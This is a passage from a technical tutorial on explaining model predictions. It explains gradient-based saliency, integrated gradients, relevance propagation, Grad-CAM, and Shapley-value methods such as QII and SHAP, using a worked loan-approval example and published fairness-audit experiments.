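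Raw gradients are also noisy. In the loan model, the gradients for salary and savings both drop from 0.8 to 0 if the two inputs add up to 1.01 instead of 0.99. That model has only one such kink, but a network of ReLUs has a great many. Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph in tiny steps into a copy that people can't tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel swung widely. They conclude that much of the speckle in saliency maps may be meaningless, though they allow that the scattered pixels could affect the network's decision.

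Even for a linear model, the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input, while the reader may want to know how much each input contributed. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a person's capital in ten years, given by 1.05 × the first investment + 10 × the second. The gradients, 1.05 and 10, are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. But for someone with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000.

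### Gradient times input

The simplest way to measure contribution is to multiply each gradient by the feature's value:

score of feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

This gives the right amounts for the two investments. It also works for a loan applicant with a salary of 0.2, savings of 0.1 and a perfect record, whose scores of 0.16, 0.08 and 0.2 add up to the model's output of 0.44. The applicant with full marks still gets 0, 0 and 0.2, because a gradient of zero multiplied by any input is zero.

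For images, the product of the gradient and the input often looks sharper than the gradient alone. Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself, since a black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad addresses the noise. It adds random noise to the image n times, computes a saliency map for each noisy copy, and averages them:

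M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + noise), with the noise drawn from a bell curve of standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad maps were consistently more coherent than raw gradients, especially for objects against a plain background. The researchers judged coherence by eye because they had no correct map for comparison, and an averaged map can look cleaner without being more faithful.

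An applicant whose salary and savings are both 0.5 is exactly at the kink in the loan model, where the gradient jumps between 0.8 and 0. SmoothGrad removes this jitter and gives both features a stable score of 0.4, because half the noisy copies fall on each side of the kink. It does not fix saturation, though. For the applicant with full marks, noise of 15% almost never brings the sum of salary and savings below 1, so both scores stay practically zero.

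SmoothGrad can also add noise to the map. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some of the noisy copies fall outside the range of possible inputs, and that this affects almost every SmoothGrad map. In a simple experiment, the proportion of added noise was as high as 12.6%. The loan applicant is an extreme case because all three features are at their maximum of 1. Half the noisy values for each feature exceed that, so seven in eight copies describe an impossible applicant.

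Developers can also train the network to have smoother gradients. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad worked best. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studies adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, together with a filter that smooths its internal feature maps, and compares the resulting networks with normally trained ones on three image datasets. Such training produces a different classifier, whose maps can't explain decisions that an existing one has already made.

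### Integrated gradients

Saturation is a problem because the gradient describes only the end of a journey. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a reference input x′ and moves in a straight line to the actual input x, averaging the gradient along the way. It then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the distance that the feature has moved:

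IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The reference input is an empty application, so all three of the loan applicant's features rise together from 0 to 1. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over a number of steps, five in the table.

| α | Salary + savings | Model's score | Gradient for salary | Gradient for savings | Gradient for record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
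| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

The exact average gradients are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, because salary and savings have a gradient of 0.8 for half of the path. Each feature moves by 1, so these are also the attributions. They add up to 1, the difference between the applicant's score and the empty application's score of 0. The values for salary and savings can be checked with a closed-form expression for integrated gradients from *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, which applies when a function depends only on a weighted sum of features. Each feature gets a share of the function's total change in proportion to its part of the change in the sum. The "min" term contributes 0.8, and salary and savings make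 up equal parts of its sum, so each gets 0.4.

Attributions that add up to f(x) − f(x′) satisfy completeness. The scores are then in units of the model's output, so a score of 0.4 means 0.4 points of output. Completeness also lets users check the calculation. The five-step attributions add up to only 0.84, so five steps are too few, while 25 steps give 0.968. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the error within 5%, and they advise users to check the total and add steps if necessary. A translation network needed 100 to 1,000 steps.

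Completeness implies another property that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity, which requires a feature to have a nonzero score if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Raw gradients fail this requirement because of saturation. They also require implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that give the same output for every input must get the same attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that attributions could otherwise carry information about a network's architecture.

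These requirements don't settle which path to take. Suppose the path through the loan model raises salary from 0 to 1 first, then savings, then the record. Salary now gets 0.8 and savings get 0, and the scores still add up to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry. If two features are interchangeable in the model, and their values equal each other in the input and in the reference, they should get the same score. The straight line is the only single path that guarantees this for every model. Averaging over several paths can also guarantee it, as a method in the next section does.

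Completeness doesn't guarantee that a feature's attribution equals the drop in score from removing it. With attributions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, losing salary would leave the applicant's score at 1, not lower it by salary's 0.4 to 0.6. The attributions divide up the total change along one path, so an operator can't subtract them one by one.

### Choosing a reference input and a path

For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the reference, because it contains no objects and usually gets a score near zero. They warn against choosing a reference by its score alone. A photograph of a microscope, altered slightly to fool the network, can score zero for "elephant", but attributions computed against it would reflect the microscope as well as the input.

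With a black reference, integrated gradients cannot highlight black objects, because it multiplies each pixel's average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is 0 wherever the image is black. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same effect for gradient times input. If a network correctly recognizes a black ball on a white background, the ball's pixels still get a score of zero, no matter how much the network depends on them.

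The loan model has the same problem. An applicant with a salary of 0.2, no savings and a perfect record scores 0.36 and is refused. With an empty application as the reference, the attributions are 0.16 for salary, 0 for savings and 0.2 for the record. The lack of savings is a large part of the reason for the refusal, but it can't show up in these attributions because the reference has no savings either. If the reference is instead the applicant with full marks, the attributions are about −0.28, −0.36 and 0, and savings become the most important feature. Both sets of attributions are complete, but they compare the applicant with different references.

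Sarpong and Commey list other references, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image, and samples from the training data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines such choices on image networks and finds that each depends on an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. A white reference image would reveal the black ball but hide a white one. Averaging over several references avoids missing one colour entirely, but the score then compares the input with a mixture of images, which is harder to explain to an operator.

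Other researchers change the path. Along a straight path from a black image, all the pixels brighten at the same rate, and the network may react erratically to the dim images in between. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses a path that depends partly on the model and brings in the least important pixels first. On a photograph of a flower pot, this left less noise outside the pot. Another method follows a sequence of blurred copies of the image, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) builds up the image's coarse structure before its fine detail. A cleaner map is easier to read, but each new path also defines contribution differently, and that definition needs to be justified.

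### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide up the output without a reference input. Their method starts with the output score, which it calls relevance, and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit j shares its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

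R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of unit i times the weight of its connection to j, and zⱼ is the total input to j. A unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from the layer above. Total relevance should be conserved from layer to layer, so that the pixels' scores add up to the output.

Conservation alone doesn't make an attribution meaningful. Bach and colleagues construct a rule that conserves relevance but gives every feature the same sign as the prediction, so no feature can count against it. The ratio rule avoids this, but its shares become very large when zⱼ is close to zero. A variant called the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, which absorbs some relevance. Another variant treats positive and negative inputs separately and lets the user choose how much weight to give each. None of these rules needs a derivative, so they also work for units whose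 output changes in steps.

However, Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input in a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs. A ReLU that is on passes its input through unchanged, so its ratio of output to input and its slope are both 1. When it is off, both are 0. Relevance propagation therefore also has the saturation problem in these networks.

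The loan model shows this, along with the effect of biases, the constants that units add to their inputs. Two small networks can compute its "min" term, and their scores match for every applicant. The table shows the relevance of salary, savings and record for the applicant with full marks, where s is salary plus savings.

| How the network computes min(s, 1) | Biases take a share of relevance | Biases take no share |
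|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − s) | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |

If biases receive a share of the relevance, both networks give the same scores as gradient times input, and the missing 0.8 goes to the biases. If they don't, relevance is conserved but the scores depend on how the network is wired. In the first network, the ReLU is off, so the record is the only feature that still feeds the output, and it gets the whole score. In the second, both ReLUs are on and relevance reaches all three features. Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation for this reason, since an operator cares about how the model behaves, not which of two equivalent networks the developers trained.

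DeepLIFT, a related method, uses a reference input and replaces each unit's slope with its average slope between the reference and the actual input. With a reference of zero, it gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 on both loan networks in a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that it usually approximates integrated gradients well but breaks down in networks that multiply units together, where its scores may no longer add up to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it, too, can give different scores for equivalent networks.

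### Grad-CAM

The methods so far score individual pixels, but people reading a heatmap usually want to know which object or region mattered. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. The method is for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of how strongly the filter responds at each position. Filters in the last convolutional layer tend to respond to parts of objects, and their feature maps still show roughly where those parts are.

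Grad-CAM first works out how much each feature map Aᵏ matters for class c, by averaging the gradient of the class score over all Z positions in the grid. It then adds up the maps with these weights and discards negative values:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σ αₖ × Aᵏ)

Averaging over the grid removes much of the pixel-to-pixel noise. The map also depends strongly on the class. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the matching animal. In a test of locating objects with the VGG-16 network, these maps had an error rate of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for saliency maps. An earlier method, CAM, did about as well at 57.2%, but it required developers to change and retrain the network, which raised the network's classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%.

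The method loses resolution. VGG-16's last grid has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224. A map can show that the cat mattered but not whether the stripes or the ears did. Discarding negative values also hides evidence against the class, and the scores don't add up to any particular quantity. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites later adaptations of gradient maps for object detectors and for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A later section discusses gradients in transformers, the type of network used in language models.

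### Maps that partly redraw the image

Selvaraju and colleagues restore fine detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by a map from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines of eyes, fur and whiskers by changing how the backward pass treats ReLUs. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU if the unit was on when the network processed the image. An older method, the deconvolutional network, passes a value back only if it is positive. Guided backpropagation requires both conditions. The three methods are otherwise nearly identical, as Simonyan and colleagues showed for ordinary gradients and deconvolutional networks.

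The crispness of guided backpropagation heatmaps is misleading. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image when applied to a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters. Such a network is untrained, so the heatmap cannot reflect anything it has learned.

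The proof considers one small patch of the image. Only filters that respond positively to the patch activate their ReLUs. These filters are random, but they all correlate positively with the patch, so their average resembles it. An ordinary gradient sums them with both positive and negative weights, so they cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the sum resembles the patch. The same happens for every patch, and together the patches form the image.

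Small patches make this easy, because a moderate number of filters is enough to reconstruct each one. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters redrew a photograph of a cat better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, which has to reconstruct the whole image at once. The deconvolutional network produced only noise until they added max-pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each neighbourhood, and then it redrew the image too.

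In a trained network the reconstruction is partial. The convolutional layers filter out patches without edges or other familiar patterns, so the background fades and the object stands out, which makes the map look even more like an explanation. To test whether the maps depend on the class, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 photographs and compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. Saliency maps differed much more between classes than guided backpropagation maps did. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a type of fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, while the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same. A later section covers tests that check other methods for the same fault by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones.

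Selvaraju and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for "cat" as for "dog", so they combined it with Grad-CAM. In the combined map, Grad-CAM selects the region and guided backpropagation fills in the detail. Sharp stripes could therefore appear on the cat simply because they are edges in a region that Grad-CAM highlighted, and an operator who sees them may wrongly conclude that the network relied on them.

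## Feature influence: replacing inputs and measuring the change

Feature influence methods replace some of an input's features with other values, query the classifier again, and record how much the output changes. Like LIME, they need only query access to the classifier, not its gradients, but they don't have to fit a surrogate.

The simplest version, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method, treats one feature at a time as unknown and measures how much the average prediction changes. In the loan model, suppose each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. The applicant with full marks scores 1. If the record is unknown, the average score is 0.9, so the record has an influence of 0.1. If the salary is unknown, the score is still 1, because savings alone bring the "min" to 1. Salary therefore has an influence of 0, as do savings.

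These numbers are a badly misleading account of the approval, since salary and savings supply 80% of the score. This is the "1 OR 1" problem from the first section, where each value seems irrelevant because the other is enough. A rule that requires both A and B causes the same problem when neither condition holds. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts only old people with high incomes. For a young person with a low income, changing either feature alone never changes the outcome.

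This happens often on real data. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they evaluated, every feature had an influence of exactly zero.

### Dividing credit among overlapping features

Štrumbelj and Kononenko deal with this by considering every subset of features. For a subset S, they compute

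Δ(S) = average prediction given only the features in S − average prediction given no features

The averages treat every possible value of a missing feature as equally likely. An earlier version of the method instead retrained the classifier on each subset of features, which required the training data and tied the explanation to one learning algorithm.

In the loan model, the average score is 0.7 when no features are known. Knowing the salary raises it by 0.2, and so does knowing the savings. Knowing both also raises it by only 0.2, which is 0.2 less than the sum of their separate effects. Štrumbelj and Kononenko call such a difference an interaction and divide it equally among the features involved, so salary and savings each get 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The record adds 0.1 no matter what else is known. The three contributions add up to 0.3, the difference between the applicant's score of 1 and the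 average of 0.7.

They prove that this procedure gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game. The features are the players, and v(S) is what a group S can win:

φᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the players in S come before player i. Datta and colleagues describe players entering a room one at a time, each receiving whatever they add to the group already inside. The Shapley value is a player's average payment over every order of entry. For three features, *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) gives the weights as 1/3 for entering first, 1/6 for joining each of the other two features alone, and 1/3 for joining both. Salary adds 0.2 when it enters first or joins only the record, but nothing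 once savings are inside, so its value is 0.2/3 + 0.2/6 = 0.1, as before.

The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement | In the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The scores add up to the value of the full group | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every group get the same score | Salary and savings get equal scores |
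| Dummy | A feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero | An unused column unrelated to the others gets 0 |
| Additivity | The scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores for each | The "min" term and the record term can be explained separately |

These axioms constrain how to divide the values v(S), but not how to choose them. They also don't guarantee that a high-scoring feature is logically relevant, as *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves for some true/false functions.

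### Estimating the values by sampling

Exact computation needs all 2ⁿ subsets, and for each subset an average over every combination of missing values. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's algorithm samples from both at once. To score feature i for one input, it takes these steps:

1. Put the features in a random order, and choose a random input y.
2. Copy y, but give it the original input's values for feature i and for every feature before i in the order.
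3. Make a second copy in the same way, except that feature i keeps its value from y.
4. Query the classifier on both copies and record the difference.

The estimate is the average difference over many repetitions. For the loan applicant's salary, the difference is 0.8 if savings come after salary in the order, the random input has no salary, and the random input has no savings. Otherwise it is 0. Each of these three conditions has probability 1/2, so the average is 0.8 × 1/8 = 0.1.

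The number of samples needed per feature depends on how much the differences vary, not directly on the number of features. In the worst case, where the variance is 1, about 65,000 samples per feature bring 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value. The variance for the applicant's salary is only 0.07, so about 4,600 samples are enough. Across 23 datasets, the largest variance that Štrumbelj and Kononenko measured for any feature was 0.44. Explaining a model that has learned little takes few samples because its output hardly changes.

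Most explanations took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop, but explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes classifier took more than an hour on a dataset of heart-rhythm records with 279 features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko accept that the method is less suitable for models with several hundred features, and point out that nobody could take in so many scores anyway.

### Quantitative Input Influence

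Datta and colleagues arrived at a similar method while looking for ways to audit software for discrimination. An auditor may care about one person's outcome, but also about how a classifier treats a whole group. Their method, Quantitative Input Influence (QII), therefore starts with a quantity of interest, Q, which is a number that summarizes the classifier's behaviour. It could be one person's chance of approval, the share of women approved, or the gap between the approval rates of two groups. The influence of feature i is

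ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

where X stands for the real inputs and X₋ᵢUᵢ for the same inputs with feature i replaced by a value drawn at random from the dataset. The draw takes no account of the person's other features, which makes it an interventional replacement. In the moving-company example from the first section, this separates gender from lifting ability even though the two are correlated.

QII measures the influence of a set of features by replacing all of them together with values from the same randomly chosen person. The table shows this for the loan applicant, first with random replacement and then with zeros.

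| Features replaced | Influence, random values | Influence, zeros |
|---|---|---|
| salary | 0 | 0 |
| savings | 0 | 0 |
| record | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| salary and record | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| savings and record | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| salary and savings | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| all three | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The marginal influence of a feature is the amount it adds to the influence of a set of features. Replacing salary adds nothing while the applicant's savings are intact, but adds 0.2 once they have been replaced. QII uses the Shapley value to average these marginal influences over all orders of replacement. Savings come before salary in half of those orders, so salary gets 0.1, which agrees with Štrumbelj and Kononenko's calculation. The two methods go through the same orders in opposite directions, with QII removing features from the full application and Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method adding them to an empty one.

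With zeros as replacements, the Shapley values are 0.4 for salary, 0.4 for savings and 0.2 for the record. With random values, the three features tied. The two results are related because, as Herren and colleagues explain, the attribution for several reference inputs is the average of the attributions for each one. Of the eight equally likely references in the loan example, only two have neither salary nor savings. Each of those gives salary 0.4 and the other six give it 0, so the average is 0.1. Having a salary or savings matters less when the comparison is with a population in which three people in four have at least one of them.

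Datta and colleagues recommend choosing the replacement to fit the question. For example, to explain why person A got a different decision from person B, an analyst can replace A's features with B's.

Integrated gradients with the same reference also gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but it doesn't always agree with Shapley values. An applicant with a salary of 1, savings of 0.5 and a perfect record also scores 1. The Shapley values for salary and savings are 0.6 and 0.2, while integrated gradients gives about 0.53 and 0.27.

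An input's influence also depends on the quantity of interest, Q. If Q is the decision instead of the score, the record's influence is 0, because the classifier approves every applicant with a salary or savings of 1 and refuses all others, whatever their record. Salary and savings then have a Shapley value of 1/8 each.

Datta and colleagues accept most of the axioms but consider additivity hard to justify for influence. They rely instead on a later proof that only the Shapley value satisfies symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one case as in another, its score in the first case must be at least as high. In their example, a person receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently larger effect on one application, the report on that application should give gender a higher score.

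The Shapley value is one of several ways to average an input's influence over subsets of the other inputs. The Banzhaf index, for example, comes from the study of voting power and gives every subset the same weight. The choice depends partly on a judgment about which combinations of changes ought to count, so a proof that the Shapley value is unique under certain axioms doesn't make it the right choice for every audit.

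### Influence in two classifiers

Datta and colleagues tested QII on classifiers they had trained themselves, not on systems in real use. They used the census data and a survey of young Americans, from which the classifiers predicted whether a person had a history of arrests. They trained four types of model on each dataset, with and without gender as an input.

The average influence of gender ranged from 0.012 to 0.149 when the classifiers had it as an input, and was exactly zero when they didn't. Ordinary measures of association hardly changed. For a logistic regression on the census data, the correlation between gender and the predicted outcome went from 0.218 to 0.215, and for a support vector machine on the arrest data it rose from 0.247 to 0.260. The gap between the outcomes of men and women changed more, but it grew in four of the eight comparisons and shrank in the other four.

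The zeros follow from the definition, since changing a column that a classifier doesn't receive can't affect its output. But the experiment does show that an auditor can't tell from correlations whether a classifier uses gender. It also shows the danger of relying on influence alone, because the classifiers without gender still treated men and women differently, as other features carried much of the same information.

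Measuring each feature's influence on the gap between groups helps identify the features that widen or narrow it. In the income classifier, randomizing marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by about 9 percentage points, while randomizing sex narrowed it by about 7. In the arrest classifier, randomizing drug history widened the gap between racial groups. The classifier's use of drug history was therefore making outcomes more equal, although an auditor might have wanted to remove the feature because it correlates with race.

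QII can also produce a report for one person. "Mr. X" is a 23-year-old from Vietnam who left school after 11th grade, has never married, and works in a craft or repair job. The classifier put him in the low-income class even though he reported capital gains of $14,344, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. In his report, the strongest influences towards the low-income class were marital status, his relationship to the head of his household, and education, rather than the ethnicity or country of origin he might have suspected. "Mr. Z" had never smoked or used drugs, but the classifier predicted that he had a history of arrests. His race, age and gender had the most influence on that prediction.

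The reports are plausible, but these classifiers were too complex for anyone to check the scores against a known answer. Datta and colleagues came closer to such a check in another experiment. They assigned ZIP codes at random and made some of them discriminatory, so that everyone in a protected group who lived there got a negative outcome. As they increased the share of discriminatory ZIP codes, the influence of gender rose almost in proportion, and the influence of marital status fell because it decided the outcome for fewer people.

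A Shapley report for one person used 37,000 samples, enough to keep errors below 0.01 with 95% confidence. The report took 7 to 9 seconds for logistic regression, a decision tree or a decision forest, but 42 minutes for a support vector machine because each query to that model was slow.

A report computed from other people's records might reveal something about them, so Datta and colleagues also tested adding random noise to protect privacy. Very little noise was enough for most measures, but the gap between a small group and everyone else needed more. For a racial group of 311 people, the noise made the result useless about 8% of the time.

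### SHAP and its link to LIME

Lundberg and Lee brought Shapley values and LIME together in SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). Their starting point is the form that LIME's surrogate already has:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here φ₀ is the base value, the other φs are the attribution, and the z′s record which features are present, as before. Lundberg and Lee require the formula to match the model's output at the input being explained (local accuracy) and to give no credit to features absent from that input (missingness). They also require that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's score must not fall (consistency). Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions, so LIME with its usual kernel must violate local accuracy or consistency.

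The same proof shows how to turn LIME into a way of computing Shapley values. KernelSHAP drops the complexity penalty and fits the formula by least squares, giving each version of the input with k of its M features present a weight of

(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, which forces the formula to match the model in both cases. For the loan model, the six remaining versions have a weight of 1/3 each. Least squares then gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Matching only the applicant's own score, as in the anchored version of LIME in an earlier section, gave 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

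The SHAP kernel has no width to set, and it doesn't favour versions close to the original input. With ten features, a version with nine present has the same weight as a version with one, and 70 times the weight of a version with five. A feature's effect is easiest to isolate when that feature is the only one present or the only one missing.

When the number of features M is large, KernelSHAP samples versions of the input instead of using them all. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it reached a given accuracy with fewer queries than the earlier sampling method, because each query helps to estimate every feature's score.

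"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" also compared SHAP with people's intuitions about simple problems. In one problem, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earned $1 for each correct answer by its best member, or $5 in total. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because the first two men share the first $4 equally and the best man alone earns the last dollar. The 52 participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that people find the division fair, but not that the scores are faithful to a complex model.

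### Exact values for trees

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which removes the need for sampling with decision trees. It computes exact values under its own rule for missing features. When a tree splits on a missing feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it.

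Doing this separately for every subset takes time proportional to T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves in the largest tree, and M the number of features. TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf. This reduces the time to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. With 100 features and a depth of 10, it replaces a factor of about 10³⁰ with a factor of 100. Explaining one prediction of a model with 1,000 such trees took 0.08 seconds. The calculation treats each tree separately and then adds up the scores, so it depends on additivity, the axiom that Datta and colleagues disliked.

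An example from the same paper shows why consistency matters. Model A gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough, and 0 to everyone else. Model B does the same but adds 10 for anyone with a cough. The table gives the scores for a patient with both symptoms, assuming all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The Saabas method, an older technique for trees, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split.

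| Method | Model A: fever, cough | Model B: fever, cough |
|---|---|---|
| Saabas | 20, 40 | 40, 25 |
| SHAP | 30, 30 | 30, 35 |

Cough matters more in model B than in model A, yet its Saabas score falls from 40 to 25 because model B's tree splits on cough first, and the method gives more credit to later splits. SHAP averages over both orders, so the layout of the tree makes no difference here. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people to divide the credit in model A, an equal split was the most common answer.

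### Two ways to replace a missing feature

The loan example so far assumes independent features. When features are correlated, as real ones usually are, the measured influence depends on how an analyst replaces the missing ones.

Suppose the lender's file gains a fourth column that always has the same value as the repayment record, and the model doesn't use it. Interventional replacement, which QII uses, ignores the features left in place. Conditional replacement draws the missing values from cases that match those features, so knowing the copy also reveals the record. Given only the copy, the average score rises from 0.7 to 0.8, exactly as it does given only the record. The two columns then share the credit:

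| Replacement | Salary | Savings | Record | Unused copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each row contains Shapley values that add up to 0.3. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of replacement are sure to agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP makes the calculation feasible by assuming the features are independent, which amounts to interventional replacement.

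Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that conditional replacement is the wrong definition and that the approximation to it is right. In their example, which has the same structure as the loan file, a model returns its first feature and ignores the second, which always equals the first. Conditional replacement gives the ignored feature half the credit. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the values v(S), and under conditional replacement v(S) changes when the second feature becomes known.

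To choose between the two, Janzing and colleagues distinguish a feature in the world from the number that someone enters into the program. A person's repayment history may be connected to many other facts about them, but the entries in the file are the only direct causes of the program's output. An analyst can change one entry and leave the rest alone. They conclude that correlations among the features are irrelevant to the question of what the program does with its inputs. They worry that researchers who improve estimates of the conditional averages are making SHAP worse.

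They support this with experiments on linear models, where they take the correct attribution to be a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. Interventional replacement came closer to this attribution on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data. That result was almost inevitable, because interventional Shapley values for a linear model are given by the same formula. The experiments illustrate the argument, but they can't persuade someone who wants correlated features to share credit.

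People who look for hidden discrimination often want to measure a feature's indirect influence. *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence* (2016) treats a feature as influential if its information reaches the model through other features. For example, a lender can stop using race and still discriminate through postcodes. Interventional replacement would give race a score of zero in this case, as QII did for gender when the classifiers didn't receive it.

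### When each replacement is useful

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, which is correlated with some of those features. Interventional replacement gave body mass index no credit. Conditional replacement gave it some and reduced the scores of the features that the model used.

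Chen and colleagues illustrate being true to the model with a logistic regression that predicts default on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their average values in that order, and measured the change in predicted risk. Following the interventional ranking reduced the risk far more than following the conditional one. Again, this largely follows from how the scores are defined, since for a linear model an interventional score is the change that results from setting a feature to its average. The result does confirm that conditional scores can direct people to features that have no effect on the model's output.

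Their other example is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. The data combined real measurements of 1,000 genes with a simulated response that depended on 40 of them. A Lasso model tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it can easily select the wrong one. Conditional Shapley values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

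However, Chen and colleagues got a similar result faster by replacing the Lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and using interventional replacement. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone studying the world can often switch to a more suitable model like this, but an operator has to explain the decisions of the model already in use. Chen and colleagues therefore consider interventional replacement the better choice for most explanations of models.

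### Problems with both

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22". With conditional replacement, the scores depend on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose the fourth column of the loan file copies salary instead of the record. Salary, its copy and savings now share 0.2 equally, so the score for savings drops from 0.1 to about 0.067, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. In a fairness audit, two analysts could reach different figures for the same classifier because only one listed a redundant column.

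Estimating the conditional averages is also difficult because each subset of features needs its own distribution for the missing values. Analysts have to build additional models of how the features are related, and errors in those models affect the explanation. Researchers are still working on this problem, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proposes a new estimator.

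Interventional replacement avoids this work, but it queries the classifier on inputs that could never occur. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a column that is always the product of two others. Replacing only that column breaks the relationship, and the classifier's response may be arbitrary because the training data contained nothing similar.

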